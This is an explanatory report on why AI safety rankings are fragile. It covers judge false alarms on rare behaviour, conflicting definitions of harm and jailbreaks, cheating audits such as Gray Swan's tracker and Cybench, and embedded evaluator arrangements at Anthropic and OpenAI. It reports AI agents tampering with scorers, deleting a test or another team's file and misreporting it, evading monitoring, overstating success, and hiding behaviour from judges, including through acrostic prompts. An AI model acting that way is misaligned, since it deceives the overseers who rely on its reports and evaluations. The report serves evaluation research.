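Safety rankings have some weaknesses that most capability rankings lack. People disagree about what counts as harm or deception, models can hide bad behaviour, and the behaviour may be so rare that a judge's false alarms outnumber the real cases. Models that are far apart usually keep their order despite these problems. It is less clear whether safety rankings are more fragile overall, because the available studies differ in too many ways besides whether they rank safety or capability.

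### What counts as harm, deception or sycophancy?

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means it scored better on tests that someone built. These tests measure whether the model did the right thing. Everyone agrees on the right answer to a school mathematics problem, but if a user asks for the right dose of a drug, one evaluator may want a direct answer, another a warning and a third a refusal.

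Benchmarks differ in what they count as harmful. In Xinran Zhang's HarmBench experiment, an answer was harmful only if it gave specific, actionable information. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, uses a broader rule in its test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes two scales from 0 to 2, one for practical help and one for treating the harmful act as acceptable. In most categories, a 2 on either scale makes the answer a violation.

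The choice between these rules can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A gives practical help in 2 percent of its answers and praises a crime without giving any help in another 4 percent. Model B gives practical help in 4 percent and only praise in 1 percent. A is safer under the narrow rule, with 2 percent of its answers counted as unsafe against B's 4 percent, but B is safer under the broad rule, with 5 percent against A's 6 percent.

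Researchers also define a successful jailbreak in different ways. According to Maple and colleagues, some count any answer that is not an explicit refusal, some require a real attempt to respond, and others require an answer that achieves the harmful goal. A model that responds to dangerous requests with vague, useless text does badly by the first definition and well by the third.

Labeling deception also requires judging what the model knew. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that announced it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one that it failed to convert. The agent mentioned the deletion in its reasoning but not in its announcement. An evaluator might call this a mistake after reading only the announcement, but a lie after also reading the reasoning. Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is just as hard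 to label, because changing an answer after a user objects is sycophantic only if the objection was bad.

The evaluator also has to invent situations in which a model might misbehave. Anthropic, quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, said that designing them involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom" and that no single team could explore them all.

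### When bad behaviour is rare

Even with an agreed definition, a judge's mistakes can reverse the order of two models that seldom misbehave. Let p be the share of a model's outputs that are really harmful, s the share of those that the judge detects, and f the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. The judge then reports

observed rate = p·s + (1 − p)·f

The first term is harm that the judge detects, and the second is false alarms. When p is small, almost every output is harmless, so even a low f produces many false alarms. In the table, the judge detects 90 percent of the harmful outputs from both models.

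| Model | True rate (p) | False-alarm rate (f) | Harm caught | False alarms | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 3% | 0.9% | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| B | 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 0.5% | 3.2% |

B produces harmful outputs three times as often as A but looks safer. Fewer than a quarter of the outputs the judge flags for A are harmful.

A judge could easily have a higher false-alarm rate for some models than for others. It is unlikely to misread a one-line refusal. But a model that explains why a request is dangerous and suggests something safer has to write about the dangerous subject, and the judge may mistake that for help with the request.

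If s and f are the same for both models, the gap between them shrinks by the factor s − f and the order stays the same, as with random errors in an answer key. If only the false-alarm rates differ, A looks worse than B when

(1 − p_A)f_A − (1 − p_B)f_B > s(p_B − p_A)

For rare behaviour, this means roughly that the difference in false-alarm rates exceeds s times the true gap. The true gap is small when both models' true rates are low, so a small difference in false-alarm rates is enough to reverse the ranking. The next table shows how high the safer model's false-alarm rate must be to reverse a threefold difference, if the judge detects 90 percent of harm and never wrongly flags the other model.

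| True rate, safer model | True rate, other model | False-alarm rate that reverses them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 3% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 30% | 20% |

Rates this low occur in practice. In 8,600 real coding sessions, Zhang, of the research group Transluce, found severe cases of agents evading monitoring and of agents overstating success, each in about 2 percent of sessions. At that rate, a judge that catches 90 percent of real cases (s) and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the other sessions (f) would raise about one false alarm for every two real cases.

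Rarity does not make a gap of a given size harder to detect by sampling. Without pairing, it takes about 375 outputs per model to show that the difference between rates of 1 and 3 percent is more than chance, but almost 4,000 for rates of 70 and 72 percent. The difficulty is false alarms, because collecting more outputs does not lower their rate.

Deception adds another problem because the better a model hides its behaviour, the less of it the judge catches, which lowers s. Suppose there are no false alarms, and model C cheats in 5 percent of runs while D cheats in 8 percent. If the judge catches 90 percent of C's cheating but only half of D's, the observed rates are 4.5 and 4.0 percent, and D looks more honest. In most capability tests, by contrast, a model cannot gain marks by hiding its wrong answers.

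### Can a fixed reference cancel the judge's errors?

Maple and colleagues compared their judge, a group of language models working in stages, with human labels. The judge passed 16.4 percent of the harmful answers as safe and flagged 37.9 percent of the safe ones as harmful. They had tuned it to miss as little harm as possible, which tends to increase false alarms.

MLCommons accepts that the absolute rates are imprecise, but argues that the judge was stable enough for relative grades. It divides each system's violation rate by that of a fixed reference system. A ratio of up to 0.5 earns "Very Good", between 0.5 and 1.5 "Good", from 1.5 to just under 3 "Fair", and 3 or more "Poor". All systems face the same judge, so the errors they share should cancel out in the ratio. "Excellent" is the exception, because it requires an absolute rate of 0.1 percent or less.

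The rare-event formula supports part of this argument. With the measured error rates, s is 0.836 and f is 0.379, so

observed rate = 0.379 + 0.457p

Errors that are the same for every system do not change the ranking, but they do not cancel out when one system's rate is divided by another's. The table uses an assumed true rate of 10 percent for the reference system and compares the measured false-alarm rate with a much lower one.

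| True rate | Correct grade | Grade if f = 37.9% | Grade if f = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Excellent | Good | Very Good |
| 10% (reference) | Good | Good | Good |
| 20% | Fair | Good | Fair |
| 50% | Poor | Good | Poor |

At the measured rate, a system that is never harmful and one that is harmful half the time would both be graded "Good". At a rate of 5 percent, only the top grade would be wrong. A judge with a false-alarm rate above 0.1 percent would usually keep even a perfectly safe system from being graded "Excellent".

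However, the measured rates cannot apply to the whole benchmark. If the judge flagged 37.9 percent of safe answers, it would have flagged at least 37.9 percent of all answers. It flagged an average of only 11.08 percent for plain prompts and 18.65 percent for jailbreaks. Even if every flagged answer had been safe, the false-alarm rates would have been only 11 and 19 percent.

The judge must therefore have had a lower false-alarm rate on the benchmark's answers than on the 859 that people had labelled, perhaps because the benchmark contained more plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. This makes the absolute rates more reliable but weakens the case for relative grades. If the false-alarm rate depends so much on the kind of answer, it probably also differs between systems that answer in different styles.

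Such a difference can reverse the ranking of two systems. If one has a true rate of 5 percent and a false-alarm rate of 15 percent, and the other has rates of 10 percent and 5 percent, their observed rates are 18.4 and 12.9 percent. Dividing both observed rates by the same reference does not change their order. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the errors may vary with the system, the attack, and the length and format of the answer. Three of the eight systems looked safer under attack than without it, and one explanation they consider is that the judge could not decode disguised answers.

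### Seven judges on the same answers

To see how errors vary, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave seven automated judges the same answers to a Chinese safety benchmark in *Who Judges the Judges?*. The answers came from four models, which each responded to 538 plain queries and 8,877 disguised ones. Several language models supplied the reference labels, and three safety experts checked samples without seeing those labels.

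On the plain queries, the reference labels put the share of unsafe answers at 0.93 percent for the best model (5 answers) and 3.35 percent for the worst (18 answers), a difference of only 13 answers. On the disguised queries, the rates ran from 11.68 to 30.05 percent. Suppose a judge caught 90 percent of unsafe answers and never flagged a safe answer from the worst model. It would reverse the order of the two models on the plain queries if it wrongly flagged about 2 percent of the best model's safe answers, compared with about 19 percent on the disguised queries.

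No judge had both the highest detection rate and the lowest false-alarm rate on the disguised queries. All seven detected fewer unsafe answers when the query used an acrostic, in which the first characters of successive lines spell out a message. A model that is especially likely to give unsafe answers to acrostics would therefore look safer than it is, whether rated by any one of these judges or by a panel of them.

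Yang and colleagues mainly compared the judges with one another. They published every judge's verdict on every answer, so other researchers can rank the four models under each judge and see whether the order changes.

### Which agents cheat least?

Some safety rankings show far larger differences than these. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its safety tests. One test measures the share of runs in which an AI agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among the 20 models listed, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8 percent.

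Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, counts three kinds of behaviour as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Someone who thinks cheating requires an attempt to fool the scorer might call this carelessness.

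Gray Swan's overview does not give an error rate for deciding whether a run contains cheating, but the rare-event formula can still show which gaps are safe. Solving it for the true rate gives

p = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

The table gives the range of true cheating rates that would fit each result if, for every model, the method catches at least 70 percent of real cheating and wrongly flags at most 10 percent of honest runs.

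| Model | Observed rate | Lowest true rate | Highest true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0% | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 0% | 5.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 0% | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | 4.6% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 9.6% | 26.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 45.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 58.7% | 89.7% |

Under these assumptions, no error in judging could put Grok 4.7 or Gemini 3.8 Flash ahead of any of the other five models in the table. The order of those two is less certain, and so is the order of the first three. Gemini 3.8 Flash could be as honest as GPT-6.2 Astra only if the method flagged more than 60 percent of Gemini's honest runs.

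The table leaves out sampling uncertainty, which is large because there are only 25 scenarios. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4 percent, almost the same as Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 percent, and Faisal reports an interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Replacing one or two scenarios could therefore reorder the leaders.

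The ranking also depends on which kind of misbehaviour a test measures. Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that an agent reads. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers.

### Three audits of cheating

Audits of cheating on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench have reported very different rates. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that NIST found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs and that the Meerkat study found it in 3.4 percent of successful runs. Kouremetis's own audit of 22 models, conducted for the security company Dreadnode, found cheating in 37.1 percent of successful runs.

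Part of the difference arises because the two rates have different denominators. Models passed 41.5 percent of runs in Kouremetis's audit, so runs that passed by cheating made up about 15 percent of all runs. That is still about 50 times NIST's rate. The models and detection methods also differed. NIST had people confirm every case of successful cheating that its software found, which keeps f close to zero. But NIST warns that the software may have missed other cases. The observed rate is therefore about p·s, which understates cheating but preserves the models' ranking if the software misses the same share of cheating for each model.

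Telling the models not to cheat also moved their cheating rates in opposite directions, unlike most changes to a rubric. The strictest of Kouremetis's prompts, which warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the overall tendency to cheat from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but anti-cheating prompts made four models cheat more.

AISI, a British government institute that tests AI models, counts attempts to cheat and found them in all of its capability evaluations, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report (茄子, 2026), gives rates for AISI's cybersecurity tests that range from 7.8 percent of 475 runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. Asking the models whether they had cheated and reading their reasoning did not reveal every case.

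The difference between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is about three times its standard error if the runs are independent, but adjacent models in AISI's ranking are too close to tell apart. All three OpenAI models cheated more often than both Anthropic models, while OpenAI's models took the first four places in Gray Swan's test. The two rankings cover different tasks and different versions of the companies' models, so this comparison does not show that the definition changed the order.

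### When experts supply the labels

Some safety questions have no answer that a judge could check, so benchmark builders ask experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. It measures how well models judge research, not how safely they behave, but it shows how far expert labels can support a ranking.

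Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, their preferences matched those of other researchers 53 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. After discussion, agreement was 68 percent on judgments in which a researcher reported strong confidence.

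Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs that one confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and limited how often each proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, each labeled with that researcher's preference. Other researchers' scores agreed with the labels an estimated 77 percent of the time, based on 85 of the pairs.

If all the researchers were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, 77 percent agreement would mean that each got about 13 percent of the labels wrong. A model with perfect judgment would then score only about 87 percent. Random errors at that rate would shrink the gaps between models by about a quarter, while biases that the researchers share could also change the ranking.

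The small number of pairs is a more immediate problem. Claude Fable 5 did best of 19 models, with 60 percent, and the standard error is

√(0.60 × 0.40/92) = 5.1 points

Fable 5's score is therefore only about two standard errors above chance, and Baig and colleagues chose it as the best of many. If 19 models each made one random choice per pair, independently of one another, the best would also score about 60 percent on average. But Fable 5's score rose from 48 to 60 percent when it spent more effort on reasoning, and a similar rise occurred when it scored proposals one at a time, which suggests that it has some real ability.

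The order of the models is even less certain. If two models disagree on 40 percent of the pairs, a lead of less than about 13 points could be due to chance, and all 19 models scored between about 41 and 60 percent. The 92 pairs reuse 50 proposals, so they provide less information than independent pairs would. Baig and colleagues report that every model except Fable 5 scored within two standard deviations of chance.

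A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. That estimate fits the schedule, in which each researcher had 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them. More time might produce better labels, but it could also reveal that researchers really disagree about which work matters.

### Is there a fair comparison with capability rankings?

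Most of the evidence that safety rankings can be stable comes from models that are far apart, such as Gemini 3.8 Flash and the leaders of Gray Swan's list. DeepSeek V3 also came last under all 12 of Zhang's HarmBench prompts. The XL-SafetyBench ranking barely changed when simulations added random label errors.

People can also agree about harm when they work from the same written standard. Nine reviewers labelled 40 of the MLCommons answers, and their agreement on the final verdict was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was only 0.54 on whether an answer treated the harmful act as acceptable and 0.63 on whether it gave practical help. The reviewers often reached the same verdict for different reasons. But 40 answers is a small sample, and one person labelled all the others.

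Capability rankings are not consistently more stable than safety and alignment rankings. Correcting the answer keys reshuffled the BIRD and POPE rankings but barely changed the HLE ranking. The capability and safety studies made different kinds of changes, ranked different numbers of models, and had different gaps between the models, so they cannot show which type of ranking is more fragile.

Researchers have studied both capability and safety rankings with item response theory, which estimates a model's ability together with the difficulty of each item. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* cites a study that reduced six capability benchmarks to less than 3 percent of their items, and another that used adaptive testing to recover full rankings on safety benchmarks. Both results suggest that many items provide overlapping information. But a shorter test that uses the original labels retains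 their errors, so neither result shows how a ranking would change with new labels.

None of the studies described here made a fair comparison between safety and capability rankings. A fair comparison would test the same models on safety and capability items that need the same kind of judgment, such as questions with open-ended answers. The same judges and annotators would label both sets, and the researchers would then change the rubric or the judge in the same way for each. They would also compare pairs of models with similar score gaps, because a ranking with smaller gaps would look more fragile whatever it measured.

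## What must be shown before one model is called better aligned than another?

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's o3 was "better aligned" than a Claude model. Anthropic described the tests as simulations of difficult or high-stakes situations, not ordinary use. Readers may take "better aligned" to describe everyday conduct, which these tests did not measure.

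### What the claim could mean

The same sentence can express claims of very different strength.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A scored better than B on this test, with this judge and rubric | A paired difference larger than chance could explain, including chance differences between runs of the judge |
| A scores better than B under every defensible labelling | The same order under each defensible rubric, judge and annotator pool |
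| A behaves better than B in use | Records of real sessions on comparable tasks, with checks for misconduct that the tests missed |

Small leads often do not support even the narrowest claim. Ayyagari concludes that gaps of less than 3 points in win rate on Arena-Hard, or less than 0.2 points on MT-Bench, were too small to support a ranking. Those limits depend on the number of prompts and how closely matched the models are, so they do not apply to other benchmarks.

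A claim that one model is better aligned under every defensible labelling has to hold for new prompts as well as new judges. Every judge may prefer model A on one set of 500 prompts because that set happens to suit A.

Good test results may not carry over to real use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives two reasons from the safety group's earlier work with OpenAI. Models behave differently when aware of being evaluated. They can also increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what users ask for as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues.

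Records of real use are hard to compare because people use different models for different work. Suppose two identical models, A and B, overstate their success in 1 percent of short sessions and 5 percent of long ones. If half of A's sessions are long but only a tenth of B's are, A's overall rate is 3.0 percent and B's is 1.4 percent. Comparing rates of rare misconduct also takes a lot of data. Even with perfect labels, an evaluator needs about 38,000 sessions per model to show that rates of 1 and 3 in 10,000 differ by more than chance.

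All three claims cover only the trait the evaluator measured. In Gray Swan's tests, OpenAI's models cheated least, while Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions. To call one model better aligned overall, an evaluator has to show that it is at least as good on every trait that matters, or state how much each trait counts.

### Ranking only the pairs that every prompt agrees on

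An evaluator can rank the pairs of models whose order does not depend on the labelling and leave the others unranked. This gives a partial order, in which model A ranks above model B only if A does better under every defensible judge configuration. Xinran Zhang's HarmBench results, with one judge model and 12 prompts, provide a worked example.

Of the 15 pairs of models, 11 keep the same order, with no ties, under all 12 prompts. GPT-4.1 ties with Kimi K2.5 under one prompt and with MiniMax M2 under another, but neither pair reverses. The other two pairs reverse. Kimi looks safer than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under 11 prompts, but Sonnet leads by 0.6 points, or about two answers, under the remaining one. Sonnet looks safer than GLM-5 under nine prompts, GLM looks safer under two, and they tie under one.

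The table shows the partial order. The last column applies the counting rule for rank confidence sets to the 11 strict pairs.

| Model | Safer under all 12 prompts than | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | Kimi, Sonnet, GLM, DeepSeek | 1–2 |
| GPT-4.1 | Sonnet, GLM, DeepSeek | 1–3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GLM, DeepSeek | 2–4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek | 3–5 |
| GLM-5 | DeepSeek | 4–5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | – | 6 |

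If a single tie does not prevent two models from being ranked, the number of ranked pairs rises to 13. MiniMax then comes first, GPT-4.1 second and DeepSeek last. Kimi ranks above GLM, but Sonnet cannot be ranked against either. Putting these three models in one tier would be simpler but would hide that Kimi looked safer than GLM under every prompt.

This partial order treats the 400 requests as fixed, so it ignores sampling uncertainty. When Zhang resampled the requests, at least two prompts disagreed about the order of Kimi and MiniMax in 16.5 percent of resamples, GPT-4.1 and Sonnet in 11.7 percent, and GLM and Kimi in 11.1 percent. All three pairs have a strict order in the table. For the other eight strict pairs, prompts disagreed in at most 1 percent of resamples. An evaluator who wanted the prompts to agree in 95 percent of resamples could rank only eight of the 15 pairs, and five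 of those only place DeepSeek last.

Even that leaves out some uncertainty. Each model answered each request only once, and Zhang excluded the 4.6 percent of answers for which the judge's output was unreadable. The judge never labeled more than 5.2 percent of GPT-4.1's or MiniMax's answers harmful, so counting the unreadable verdicts differently could affect their order.

### Who decides what is defensible?

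The partial order depends on which configurations the evaluator includes. Zhang's 12 prompts share one judge and one definition of harm. When Zhang divided the prompts among three judge models, the mean Kendall's tau between rankings fell from 0.89 to 0.74, which means that two rankings differed on an average of about two of the 15 pairs instead of one. Broader definitions of harm would probably leave fewer pairs ranked.

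A critic could object that if a ranking must hold under every configuration, a large enough set of configurations will leave no models ranked. For example, suppose A is safer than B, but each configuration has an independent 2 percent chance of reversing their order. A would rank above B under all of 12 configurations 78 percent of the time, but under all of 100 only 13 percent of the time.

One remedy is to count a configuration only if it applies the stated definition and matches human labels well enough on a sample. Zhang could not exclude any prompt this way, because no humans had labelled the answers. Another option is to require less than unanimity. Requiring agreement under 11 of 12 prompts, for example, would place Kimi above Sonnet. But anyone could influence the result under such a rule by adding near-copies of a favourable prompt, whereas adding an exact copy changes nothing under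 unanimity.

If two models still have no consistent order after the evaluator removes the faulty configurations, the results don't support the claim that one is safer under every defensible labelling. The evaluator can still claim that one is safer under a particular judge and rubric, as long as both are named. Large differences between models are less of a concern because they persist across many changes of judge and prompt.

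Human labels can show whether a judge applies a definition accurately, but they cannot settle whether praising a crime without helping to commit it should count as harm, because that is a value judgment. It makes sense for the people who will rely on the ranking, such as customers or regulators, to choose the definition, and for researchers to test which judges can apply it. Whoever decides should publish the list of admitted configurations and the reasons for it.

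### A procedure for comparing two models

An evaluator who wants to make the stronger claims could proceed in this order:

1. Define the trait in writing, including how to treat borderline cases.
2. Choose the items, the main rubric and judge, and the list of alternatives before seeing any results.
3. Have people label a random sample of each model's outputs, and measure the judge's errors separately for each model.
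4. Keep every annotator's labels, not just the majority verdict.
5. Rerun the judge, then repeat the ranking with the alternative rubrics, judges and annotators.
6. Rank only the pairs whose order holds up, and report tiers where the data cannot separate the models.

Two published protocols give details for the fifth step. Ayyagari proposes running the judge at least five times with stored responses turned off and publishing the scores from every run. Results should come from at least two judges from different model families, or the claim should be limited to the named judge. Neighbouring models count as tied unless a paired bootstrap separates them. Five runs is a compromise to limit cost, since a model that loses a comparison in all five could still have up to about a 45 percent chance of winning the next.

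Norman and colleagues based a protocol for choosing a judge on their June 2026 study of 21 judges. It includes at least three runs, both orders of the answers, and two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers. If a judge's agreement with itself exceeds 0.95, the evaluator should also check that the judge's preference for one position is below 10 points. That limit is generous, since DeepSeek V3.2 would pass with a preference of 9.4 points.

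Norman and colleagues also recommend correcting a judge's agreement with human labels for chance, using Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Raw agreement can mislead when the behaviour being judged is rare. If 2 percent of outputs are harmful, a judge that calls everything safe agrees with people 98 percent of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is zero. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 85 percent of human verdicts but had a kappa of only 0.51. Chance explains only part of that gap, because with three equally common labels, chance agreement would be a third and kappa would be about 0.77. The rest probably arises because the 85 percent excludes comparisons that people called ties.

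Neither protocol includes the third step, measuring the judge's errors separately for each model. A judge can have a high overall kappa and still raise more false alarms for one model, which can be enough to reverse the ranking of two models that rarely misbehave. If false-alarm rates are around 3 percent, estimating the difference between two models to within 1 percentage point takes about 2,200 labeled harmless outputs per model. Having people check every output the judge flags, as NIST did in its audit of cheating, takes fewer labels, but finding missed cases still requires checking a sample of unflagged outputs.

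Researchers have tested parts of this procedure:

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Written definition | Nine reviewers agreed closely on 40 MLCommons answers |
| Choices fixed in advance | Some studies have registered their predictions, but they did not test whether this makes rankings more accurate |
| Judge errors measured for each model | Correcting judges with human votes improved rankings of preferred chatbots, but the tests did not cover safety rankings |
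| Individual labels kept | In Jha's data, one rule for settling split votes moved four of six models |
| Reruns and changed choices | Several experiments exposed unstable orders and biased judges |
| Partial order or tiers | Arena already lets models share a rank, but the partial order across judge configurations is only a proposal |

None of these experiments tested the whole procedure, or checked whether rankings made this way predict how models behave in use better than ordinary rankings do. Zhang also recommends reporting results over several prompts, but describes this and the study's other advice as observations, "not validated protocols".

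### When a developer ranks its own models

A developer that compares its own model with a rival's often decides what good behaviour is, trains its model towards that definition, builds the test and chooses the judge. The comparison can then favour its own model even if the developer is honest. If one company trains its model to refuse a doubtful request and another trains its model to answer with a warning, each model will probably do better on its own developer's test.

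Developers can also choose which rank to report if they pick the prompt after seeing the results. In Zhang's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked third under one prompt, fourth under nine and fifth under two. Sonnet was also the judge, so another judge would be needed to test whether a preference for its own answers affected its rank.

When a company's models are tested by a rival, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with each other's, the developer no longer controls the labels, but the rival also has an interest in the result. An outside evaluator may have no such interest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

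Financial independence does not guarantee an assessor control over the questions or the labels. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors in September 2026, including time to fix problems before publication. An assessor with no financial tie to OpenAI might still spend its time on questions that OpenAI chose.

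### What outside evaluators can check and publish

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who use company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

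In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's terms come from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's publication terms. The table compares three of the arrangements.

| Evaluator | What it can examine | Limits on publication |
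|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and non-public information | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected alignment evaluations, transcripts and a few models, including their raw reasoning | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control during training, testing or internal use | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

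Transluce's six-week pilot most directly addresses who sets the labels, because Transluce staff will review how well OpenAI's own evaluations detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). OpenAI must approve the staff and decides whether to grant any request for further access. Transluce accepts no payment, and it can report which requests OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions. OpenAI's board-level safety committee will receive the unredacted report.

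Apollo's work comes closer to measuring how models behave in use, since it covers OpenAI's internal use of its models. But Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. It sets its own priorities within the agreed access.

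METR's first reports from Anthropic show how redaction can work in practice, though they concern how far AI is speeding up AI research, not alignment. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this was because it could help other developers move faster. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR was able to disagree in part with the company. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

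OpenAI's terms drew more criticism because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that the assessors have narrow scopes, that they cannot read the company's internal messages, and that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by early December, Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, and Nightingale researchers warned that the limits could prevent a definite finding.

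Each announced assessment examines one company's models, so none will rank models across developers. METR has agreements with both companies and could in principle apply the same rubric to both sets of models. Readers could check the resulting ranking only if both companies let METR publish the individual labels, or at least each model's results under every judge configuration.
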